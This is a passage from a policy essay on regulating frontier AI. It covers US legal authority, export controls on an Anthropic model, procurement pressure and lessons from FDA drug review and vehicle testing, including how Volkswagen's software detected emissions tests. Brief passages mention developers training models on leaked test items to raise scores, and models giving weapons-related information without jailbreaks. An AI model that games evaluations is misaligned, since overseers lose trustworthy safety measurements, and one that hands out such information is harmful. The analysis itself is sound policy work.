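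Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which developers to regulate by company size. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They compare AI firms to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight because of the bank's own actions, whereas a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. Rules for the whole company could also address lax security or a dangerous model used only internally. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but courts have long experience of seeing through such arrangements.

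A trigger based on company size misses small companies with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer. A designer could reduce the gaps by using two triggers in sequence. Company size or computing power would determine who must run a screening test, and the result would determine which models get a full examination. Companies required to screen could not avoid the full examination by choosing not to look for dangerous abilities, but small developers below the first threshold would still escape screening.

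### Why an American agency needs a statute

A US agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has recently made it harder for agencies to claim new powers under old laws. Mark and Scher (2025) explain two relevant decisions in *Governing AI R&D*.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the agency set standards for these plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency read to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The US Supreme Court held that a change with such large consequences for the energy market needed clear authorisation from Congress, and that the agency had none. Under this principle, known as the major questions doctrine, the greater the political or economic importance of a power, the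 more plainly a statute must grant it.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was permissible. Judges can still give weight to the agency's interpretation, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time it is.

Mark and Scher are certain that licensing AI models would count as a major question, and they find no existing law that clearly authorises it. NIST, CAISI's parent body, can write standards but cannot enforce them. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither can control the release of a general-purpose model. The Defense Production Act lets a president secure supplies for national defence, which is nearly the opposite of keeping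 a product off the market. President Biden relied on the Act for his 2023 AI order, but courts never ruled on whether it gave him that authority, because nobody challenged him before Trump revoked the order.

An article in Just Security also predicts that courts would block any mandatory licensing scheme without a plausible basis in statute. If that is right, Trump gave up little when he disclaimed a licensing requirement, because he could not have imposed one by executive order alone.

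According to Mark and Scher, a statute would have to make clear that powers such as restricting the release of weights fall within the agency's authority, but Congress would not need to foresee and spell out every policy. The Center for American Progress suggests giving the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

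### Export controls as a substitute

Without such a statute, officials in June 2026 turned to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" technologies, those with both civilian and military applications. Cremean (2026) argues in *AI Export Controls* that commercial AI is dual-use.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce usually sends these letters to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers, often in China, and frequently follows up with a public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025.

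The letter to Anthropic was far broader. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But it applied the licence requirement to every foreign person in the world, including, for example, a Canadian lawyer using Fable to check contracts.

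Whether Commerce had the power to do this depends largely on whether someone who uses a model remotely has received an export. The user types a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Export rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

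One of the government side's two main arguments is that access can gradually give away the technology. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release.

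The better argument concerns what the model writes. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that export rules control information by its content, whoever or whatever produced it. A missile guidance design is just as dangerous if a chatbot provides it as if it were on paper. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, and every model produced information that export law probably controls in at least one weapons category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. On this argument, the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and it may be liable even if a user tricked the model.

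That could justify controls on particular answers, and perhaps on a model that cannot be stopped from giving them. It is a weaker basis for the June letter, which named no controlled information and covered harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks a blanket ban would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which is what the two sides disputed. Controls on the weights would fit the law best, but they would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff, including some of the people needed to repair the model.

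On balance, the case against treating all remote access as an export is stronger. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to judge the question for itself, and Commerce would be defending a reading that contradicts the advice it has given since 2009. But courts may not test the theory for some time. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. HSF Kramer suggests that companies may do better by cooperating than by suing, which is sensible advice for a company but leaves a legally doubtful power in place.

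Commerce has since claimed broader authority. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, although the Remote Access Security Act had not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had itself pressed for that act. The same rule removed the Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Developers lost the only published threshold for when export law covered a model, while Commerce could still use the private letter.

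An export control is an odd safety test even when its legal basis is firm, because it restricts foreigners but leaves an American criminal free to use the same model. Anthropic had to shut Fable down for everyone in June, but it has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationalities, so a future letter might cut off only foreign customers.

### Procurement as compulsion

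As a customer, the government can also pressure developers. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) describes three ways a voluntary test could become a requirement in practice.

1. Congress can set a condition for federal purchases. Under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, agencies must buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers began to document that their products complied, other large buyers asked for the same documents, and many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product for everybody.
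2. The president can issue an order, which officials then turn into purchasing rules and contract clauses. FedRAMP, a scheme for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical necessity for selling those services to the government, and Congress later made it law.
3. An individual agency can favour tested models when it compares bids, with no new law or general rule. It might make testing a condition of bidding, or simply give tested products a better score. Tillipman thinks the better score is often more powerful at first, because it changes what companies do before anyone has announced a requirement.

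The pressure would also reach companies that never sign a federal contract. A contractor that builds a service on somebody else's model is responsible for the whole product, so it has reason to demand the same assurances from the model's developer. The Energy Department already has an AI clause on political neutrality that binds subcontractors at every level.

Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, about what could happen. The precedents make that outcome plausible, and so do the incentives of the officials who buy software. Few of them can judge a model's hacking ability, and none wants to have chosen a model that later causes a disaster. A record of government testing would reassure them, even though "covered" status is a warning about what a model can do, not an endorsement.

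Procurement has the advantage of relying on powers that agencies plainly have. However, it cannot stop a release, and it has little influence over a developer whose customers do no federal work. It also gives companies a poor way to contest a mistake, because a losing bidder can challenge the published terms of a competition but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them. FedRAMP gradually became a requirement, with a baseline that suppliers could read. The AI framework could become a requirement in the same way, even though suppliers cannot read its baseline.

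## How drug regulators combine public standards with confidential data

The FDA publishes the standard that every new drug must meet, but it keeps most of what it knows about a particular drug confidential until it approves it. Outsiders may therefore wait years to see how a company and the FDA agreed to test a drug, so the Semafor columnist's claim that drug approval methods are not secret is only partly right.

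### How silence stopped meaning yes

In 1937, selling a poisonous medicine was not a federal offence. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Sulfanilamide Disaster*, an article for the FDA's magazine, that officials had a case against the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. The company would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution".

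Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but the FDA could not check whether the drug worked, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The law also limited the FDA's review to 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, got around this limit by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. This worked only because she was persistent and kept finding good reasons to call the application incomplete.

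Under the 1962 amendments, a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA's review time had run out. The amendments also gave the FDA 180 days for its review and required evidence that a drug worked. The first change made sense as a response to thalidomide, but the evidence requirement was an odd one, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating drug companies' prices and advertising, had introduced the bill before the scandal broke, and the scandal helped to pass it.

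*Certified Safe* reports that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States, even though Kelsey never approved it. The company had given samples to American doctors for supposed trials. Today, under the U.S. Code (2011), a company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after sending the FDA its plan and early data, unless the FDA orders a hold. A trial on a limited number of closely watched patients can therefore start without the FDA's explicit approval, but selling the drug requires it.

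### What the public standard requires

The FDA must refuse to approve a drug if the company has not tested its safety "by all methods reasonably applicable", or if the tests do not show that the drug is safe. Too little information is reason enough to refuse, so a company gains nothing by leaving a question unexamined. The FDA must also refuse if it lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect described on its proposed label.

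The U.S. Code defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. In practice this has usually meant at least two successful trials, though the FDA may accept one trial backed by confirmatory evidence. The company chooses which effect to claim, so if it wants to sell a pill for relieving back pain, it has to show that the pill relieves the pain but not that it treats the cause.

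This standard has no numerical threshold like the driving test's 15 faults. Officials must judge whether the evidence is substantial and whether the benefits are worth the side effects. The FDA publishes regulations and extensive guidance explaining how it makes these judgments. The guidance is not binding on the FDA or on companies, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Readers can learn much about how the FDA judges trials in general from these documents, but a company has to ask the agency what it will accept for a particular drug.

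### One drug's path through the FDA

| Step | What the public can see | What the company can see |
|---|---|---|
| Request to begin human trials | Nothing, unless the company has announced it | The FDA's written reasons, if it orders a hold |
| Meetings about trial design | Nothing | The minutes, on request |
| Trials | A registry entry, for most trials after the earliest phase | The results, once the trial ends |
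| Application to sell | Whatever the company announces | Its own data and the FDA's questions |
| Advisory committee, if there is one | An open session and a summary of the data | The same |
| Approval | The FDA's reviews, without trade secrets | The decision and the reasons |
| Refusal | Since 2025, often a redacted letter | The whole letter |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA will not disclose even the existence of an investigational new drug application (IND), which is a request to begin trials, unless somebody has already made it public. A competitor who learned of an application would know which disease the company was working on, possibly years before any product appeared.

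The company then has to decide how to run the trials that will make or break the drug. For this it can request a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews the design of a trial before it begins. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. The company normally meets FDA staff to discuss the proposed trial and how it fits into the plan for the drug.
2. It submits the full protocol, including the planned statistical analysis, with specific questions. The FDA does not accept a trial that has already begun.
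3. The FDA takes up to 45 days to review the protocol, and the two sides try to settle their differences in that time.
4. If they agree, the FDA confirms in writing that it accepts the critical parts of the design.

Those parts include which patients can enter the trial, what dose they get, how the results will be analysed, and the endpoint, which is the outcome that determines whether the drug worked, such as survival after two years or a score on a depression questionnaire. An agreement protects the FDA as well as the company, because it stops a company from finishing a trial, looking through forty outcomes and then naming the one that improved as the endpoint.

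The agreement does not guarantee approval, because the trial may fail or other parts of the application may be weak. If the FDA wants to withdraw from it because a serious scientific issue has come up, the head of the reviewing division must put the decision in writing and offer the company a meeting. According to Healthcare Packaging, the FDA granted more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997, when Congress established the procedure, and the final guidance.

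The public sees none of this as it happens. Two companies with similar drugs could get different advice and never find out. This is the weakest point in the comparison between open drug testing and secret AI testing. But either company can cite the same published statute if it thinks the FDA has asked for too much.

### The confidential application

When the trials are over, the company applies to sell the drug. Even if the company has announced its application, the FDA may not release the data in it before sending an approval letter. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) makes an exception that lets the commissioner disclose a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a pending issue. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), from the American consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, quotes the same restriction as a barrier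 to publishing refusals to approve drugs.

Such a summary is usually given at an open meeting of an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the FDA on whether to approve a drug. Under the U.S. Code, each panel must include at least two specialists in the disease, a consumer representative and a representative of drug makers with no direct interest in the matter. Full-time government employees who administer drug law may not vote. The FDA can reject a panel's advice, but the responsible official must consider it and, within 90 days, either announce a decision or explain the delay.

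An advisory committee meeting may be the only chance for outsiders to question the evidence before the FDA decides on a drug, but the FDA does not always have to hold one. If a drug has a new active ingredient, the agency must either send it to a committee or summarise in its decision letter why it did not.

The law also limits how long the company's data stay secret. Except in extraordinary circumstances, anyone can request the safety and effectiveness data once the company has abandoned the application or lost its last appeal against a refusal. The same applies once a generic copy of an approved drug could lawfully go on sale. By then the data have lost much of their commercial value, because competitors no longer need to repeat the trials. After a refusal, however, a company may spend years trying again before it abandons the application. During that time the public cannot see the data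 and, until recently, could not see the FDA's reasons either.

### What approval makes public

Most of a drug's application file becomes public after the FDA approves it. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA must post its "action package", which contains the documents its staff wrote while reviewing the application, within 30 days of approval. For other drugs, it must post the package within 30 days of the third request for it. The FDA must also publish a summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless the review needs redaction.

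Congress requires the FDA's summary of a drug review to record critical issues and disagreements, both with the company and among the reviewers, and to explain how the FDA resolved them. Managers who disagree with a reviewer must write their own review, because nobody may alter a scientific review once it is final. So if a reviewer thought the heart risks were too high and the director overruled her, a doctor can later read both arguments. The FDA leaves out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as how the company makes the drug.

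These rules help mostly with drugs that are approved. CSPI's president and a colleague proposed 32 further changes in a medical journal. CSPI's *Now is the time to act on 32 FDA transparency reforms* notes that 17 of them came from a 2017 report and had still not been made. One obvious gap in the rules concerned drugs the FDA refused to approve.

### The fight over refusal letters

When the FDA cannot approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them. The FDA used to keep these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients relied on the company's description of the problems.

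In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters refusing drug approval with the press releases companies issued afterwards. The press releases mentioned 93 of the letters' 687 reasons for refusal, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the bank TD Cowen, recalled a company that kept insisting it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. When she obtained the letter and the meeting minutes, she found that the FDA's position was clear and consistent.

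The FDA began publishing complete response letters in July 2025. The first batch of more than 200 all concerned products that had since won approval, and most were already online in the approval packages, according to Eglovitch (2025) in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The bigger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. The agency removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leaves in the company's name. By August 13, 2026, its database held 458 letters, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA complete response letters dataset*.

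In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of a drug maker it did not name, calling the publication of rejection letters unlawful. The petition asked the FDA to stop, or at least to warn a company before publishing its letter and give it 10 days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. Some of the published letters concerned applications that the companies had never announced. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing certain letters is "just not legal", because FDA regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential.

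This legal objection is serious. An agency has to follow its own regulations until it changes them, and the FDA seems to see the problem, since it has asked Congress for explicit authority and planned a new rule. Eva Temkin, a former FDA lawyer, made the related complaint in BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump* that the agency was forcing transparency on companies without a transparent process of its own.

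The commercial objection is more mixed. The petition complained that a letter to Immedica Pharma had given competitors a "roadmap" to FDA approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. Some of the information in such a letter belongs to the company, which paid for the trials that exposed the problem. But the FDA's view of what would be enough for approval is part of the public standard as officials apply it. If the letter did give competitors a roadmap, they presumably lacked that guidance before.

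Redaction also takes time. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered publishing the letters and decided against it. He later wrote that the issue was "never industry objections; it was FDA resources." Josh Morrison, a columnist for Life Science Leader, thinks this problem remains unsolved and may determine whether the policy lasts.

The FDA stopped publishing new rejection letters in April 2026, and a government spokesperson confirmed the pause in July (Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*). Days later, the FDA resumed publication with 16 letters, according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). On November 12, the headline of Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) suggested another pause. But Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday*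 (2026) reported that two letters from later in November were on the FDA's website by December 2.

The FDA had planned to propose its new rule in October 2026, although RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* warned that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the policy, left in May. Statute requires the FDA to release approval packages, but for now the public will see the letters only if officials keep posting them.

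### Europe publishes the company's reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, releases more evidence than the FDA. Under its Policy 0070, in force since 2015, the EMA publishes the clinical reports that companies submit. These are the companies' own accounts of how they ran each trial and what they found, and can be thousands of pages long. Outside scientists can use them to redo part of the regulator's work. The FDA mainly publishes its own staff's reviews of such reports, which let scientists follow the agency's reasoning. Neither agency publishes individual patients' records.

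The European policy also covers refused and withdrawn applications, and EU law separately requires the EMA to publish its refusals with the reasons. Before the EMA publishes a report, the company marks what it considers commercially confidential and justifies each proposed deletion, and the EMA decides whether to accept it. This is close to the procedure the anonymous petitioner wanted from the FDA.

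Companies fought disclosure in Europe as well. PTC Therapeutics sued to stop the EMA from giving a trial report to someone who had requested it. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the company and rejected the idea that such reports are confidential by default. A company has to show how releasing particular passages would harm it.

Gottlieb's worry about resources turned out to apply in Europe, where the regulator has to pay staff to read thousands of pages before publishing them. The EMA suspended most publication under the policy in late 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 products and resumed in September 2023, at first only for medicines with new active substances.

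### Why a public standard does not spoil the test

A molecule will have the same effect on a patient's liver whether or not its maker has read the regulations. A company that studies the standard can choose a better dose or drop a weak drug early, but these are improvements in what the test is meant to measure. An AI developer that obtains the test items can train its model on them, which may raise its score without making it safer.

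Blinded drug trials depend on keeping the allocation list secret. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, because their hopes could influence the results if they knew. Like the secret driving route, the list needs to stay secret only until the test is over. The FDA can publish everything else about a trial's design without weakening the trial, so its reasons for keeping designs private are commercial.

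Faking a result is also difficult, because a company would need many people to help or be careless. A large trial produces records at many hospitals, under doctors who don't work for the company, and the FDA can inspect those records. If an application turns out to contain an untrue statement of a material fact, the FDA must withdraw its approval after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing.

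### How companies can still game it

A company can, without faking anything, run many trials and hope that enough succeed. By the usual statistical convention, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking better than placebo in any single trial. If the company runs two trials and both must succeed, the chance that a useless drug passes is 1 in 1,600. But if it runs ten and shows the regulator only the best two, the chance is again about 1 in 40. The FDA guards against this by requiring full reports of all the investigations, so its reviewers also see the eight failures.

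Doctors and patients may not see the trial results that companies give regulators. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 approved antidepressants with the articles in medical journals. The companies had registered 74 trials with the FDA, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of these trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the registered trials positive.

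In each of the trials behind the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the main outcome named in the protocol, and the article presented a different, favourable result as if it had been the main one. This misled journal readers because they did not have the protocol, but it did not mislead the FDA, which had a copy.

Turner and colleagues could find this out only because they could obtain the FDA's reviews of approved drugs. Their study is good evidence for publishing results as well as standards, but it also shows that the regulator's private file was much more accurate than the public literature. Congress has since required companies to register most trials in a public database and report the results there. When a company applies to sell a drug, it must certify that it has complied.

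The regulator and the company may also disagree about which endpoint matters. In November 2026 the FDA refused ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics. Hobbs cites it as a drug that met its primary endpoint but was still some way from approval. Summit said the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in overall survival, meaning how long patients live, and added that no approved treatment in the same setting had shown one. The definition of substantial evidence could not settle this dispute. Cancer trials often measure how long a tumour takes to grow because this gives results sooner, but a drug can slow a tumour without lengthening a patient's life. If the regulator accepts the quicker measure, companies will develop drugs that do well on it, and these may not be the drugs patients need most.

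### Commercial secrets and security secrets

Nearly all the secrecy in drug regulation protects companies from their competitors, which makes it fairly easy to manage. The company knows which passages are sensitive and can consent to their release. If the FDA reveals too much by mistake, a company loses money. The secrets also lose value with time, so Congress could tie disclosure to events such as approval or the arrival of generic copies.

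The FDA rarely deals with information that could help someone attack the public. The closest it comes is probably in reviewing treatments for exposure to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents. The FDA explains that it amended its regulations in 2002 to accept evidence from animals instead of humans when human trials would be unethical, such as exposing volunteers to a lethal nerve agent to test an antidote. It published that rule in the Federal Register like any other. Knowing what evidence an antidote needs is very little help to someone who wants to make the poison.

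A benchmark for AI hacking contains more dangerous material. Its working attacks belong to the government or its contractors, and releasing them would hurt people who had no say in the decision. They would be unsafe to publish even if an AI company consented or its model were approved. Drug law's protection for trade secrets is therefore a reasonable precedent for guarding a developer's weights and training methods, but a poor one for deciding how to handle the benchmark.

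## How vehicle regulators use public tests, and how carmakers gamed them

American car safety regulators publish more about their tests than drug regulators do. A manufacturer can read the limits its car must meet, the steps the government's laboratory will follow and the check sheets the technicians will fill in. Congress required much of this openness, and courts have twice ruled against the government for leaving part of a test vague. But a manufacturer that knows exactly how a test works can build a car that does well in the test but much worse on the road, as Volkswagen did.

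### The American system, step by step

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 because voluntary industry standards had done too little to reduce road deaths. Under the U.S. Code, each safety standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. A standard is practicable if manufacturers can meet it at a tolerable cost, though it may require technology they are still developing. It is objective if measurements, rather than anyone's opinion, determine whether a car passes.

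The rest of the system follows from those requirements. NHTSA described most of it in its 2020 notice on test procedures. Its *OVSC Mission*, a guide to the agency's compliance office, covers the testing and what happens after a failure.

1. NHTSA writes a standard, which combines a performance requirement with the conditions for measuring it. One standard, for example, limits how far a dummy's chest may be compressed in a crash at up to 35 mph. More than 60 standards were in force in 2020.
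2. The agency publishes a laboratory procedure for the standard, with detailed instructions for the contractors who run its tests.
3. The manufacturer certifies the car and puts a label on it. It can base the certification on the government's test or on its own simulations and engineering analysis.
4. Each year NHTSA selects some models at random, buys them from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories.
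5. If a car fails, the manufacturer can examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. NHTSA's engineers analyse the data and may tell the company that a recall is in order.
6. If the company refuses, the agency holds a public hearing and makes a final decision. It can order the company to notify owners and repair the cars free of charge, and it can sue if the company still refuses.

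The manufacturer knows almost everything about this test except which cars NHTSA will buy. NHTSA buys them from dealers, which also prevents a company from supplying a specially prepared car. It has run this programme since 1968 and considers it a strong incentive for companies to check their own production.

NHTSA warns that it can change its laboratory procedures without notice and that they may be less strict than the standard itself, so it advises manufacturers to test more stringently and leave a margin of safety.

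The agency can also seek a recall for a safety defect, even if the car meets every standard. This lets it address dangers that nobody thought to write a standard for.

### What an "objective" standard rules out

In the early 1970s NHTSA tried to make manufacturers install "passive" restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. In practice this meant airbags. A car would pass if the forces on a crash dummy stayed below set limits. The agency specified the dummy by citing an engineering society's document. Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers sued.

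The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled on the case, *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, in 1972. Writing for the majority, Judge Peck (1972) rejected the companies' argument that the government could only require technology that already existed. But he agreed with them about the dummy. Its neck could be very stiff or very flexible and still meet the specification, which would significantly change the forces on its head. The specification also left too much latitude in how to build the chest and head. Two laboratories could therefore crash identical cars with dummies that met the specification and get different results.

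Peck held that an objective test must give identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings. NHTSA had admitted that its specification for the test dummy was incomplete, but it promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if differences between dummies explained the failure. Peck called this promise illusory because officials would have to judge what had caused the failure. The court struck down the paragraph on the dummy and told the agency to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a better specification.

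Judge Miller dissented in part. He thought the law required only the safety standard to be objective, and that the injury limits were the standard while the dummy was just a way to check compliance. He also thought "objective" should mean measurable, and he objected that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device likely to save lives. In a later case brought by Ford, the Sixth Circuit acknowledged that its ruling had indefinitely postponed every option for cars built after August 1973 except seat belts that kept the engine from starting until people fastened them. The fight over passive restraints was still going on in 1983, when it reached the Supreme Court in the *State Farm* case.

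Even so, the majority's view seems better for a system of self-certification. A manufacturer faces penalties if it certifies a car that doesn't comply, so it needs to know that the government's test will give the same result as its own careful test. Peck was willing to let the government require companies to invent a safety device, provided the government defined the test for it.

A second Chrysler case, in 1998, involved a smaller gap in the standard for seat belt anchorages. The anchorages had to withstand a pull that rose to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and then hold for 10 more. The laboratory applied the force through a metal block shaped like a pelvis, but the standard did not specify where on the seat to put it. Chrysler put the block against the seat back, and its cars passed. The government's contractor put it further forward, and an anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829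 pounds. NHTSA sought a recall of about 91,000 cars.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed the recall order. Chief Judge Edwards (1998), in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, pointed out that NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and that the agency had tested cars that way. He wrote that Chrysler might have worked out the required position with "extraordinary intuition or with the aid of a psychic", but the law did not require that. He relied partly on the Safety Act and partly on the constitutional right to due process, under which the government must give fair notice of a rule before it takes someone's property for breaking it. He treated the recall like a fine because recalls are expensive for a company.

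After these two rulings, an agency could hardly enforce a vehicle safety standard it had never published, since it can lose a recall over the position of a block. The Sixth Circuit was interpreting one statute about cars, but fair notice is a much broader principle, and a company forced to withdraw another product for failing an unpublished test could raise the same objection. However, the 1998 ruling did not extend to safety defects, and neither ruling restricts a government that only gives advice.

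### Type approval in Europe

European countries use type approval for cars. A manufacturer takes a new model to the approval authority of one EU country. The authority has the model tested by a technical service, an organisation it has designated to run tests. One country's approval is valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer must also show that the cars it produces match the approved design.

The requirements are public, as they are in the United States, but the manufacturer gets a definite answer before it starts selling. The main weakness used to be that, after approval, authorities did relatively little testing of the cars people bought. A manufacturer could also choose which country's authority to approach, paid the technical service, and could present a carefully prepared example of the car. The EU responded with a law, in force since September 2020, that keeps approval before sale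 and adds some of the later checks used in the American system. It requires member states to check cars already on the market and lets the European Commission test cars and order recalls itself.

The United States also requires approval before sale for a car's exhaust emissions, although carmakers certify the brakes themselves. Under the Clean Air Act, every vehicle sold there needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's statement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen obtained this approval for cars that behaved differently during the required test.

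### How Volkswagen's software detected the test

Laboratories usually measure a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. One American pattern simulates a city trip with frequent stops, lasting 1,877 seconds and covering 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators publish the pattern so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test fairly. A manufacturer therefore also knows how far the car will have travelled at each moment of the test.

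Volkswagen used this knowledge in the software that controlled its diesel engines. The software tracked the time and distance travelled, among other things, and turned off some of the pollution controls if these did not fit a test. It also used the position of the steering wheel, according to a University of Waterloo case study. This is an easy way to detect a dynamometer, because a car being tested on one stays in place and does not need steering.

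Volkswagen had practical reasons to turn the controls off. Some of the controls burned extra fuel. Contag and colleagues also cite a legal complaint by New York's attorney general, which alleged that Volkswagen's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the rules required 120,000.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and Volkswagen engineers suspected the cause was too much time in "dyno mode", the cleaner setting intended for tests. According to the Justice Department's account, reproduced by DieselNet, two managers heard this explanation and encouraged the engineers to keep the software hidden. In 2014 the engineers changed the software so that a car would start in "street mode" and switch to dyno mode only when it detected a test.

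Contag and colleagues later examined 926 versions of the software for the same type of engine controller, covering eight years, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. A defeat device is anything that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, apart from a few permitted exceptions. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the controller, had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it. In the Fiat 500X, they also found a simpler device that relied on a timer, which can work as a crude way to recognise a test when the test's length is public.

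### The measurements that exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how clean European diesel cars were on American roads. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of its members. The researchers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California.

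*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the cars, but Thiruvengadam's slides identify them. The table gives the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | On the road | On the dynamometer |
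|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The official test starts with a cold engine, which normally pollutes more. The researchers started their road tests with warm engines, which should have given the Volkswagens an advantage. The Passat also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, though it met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

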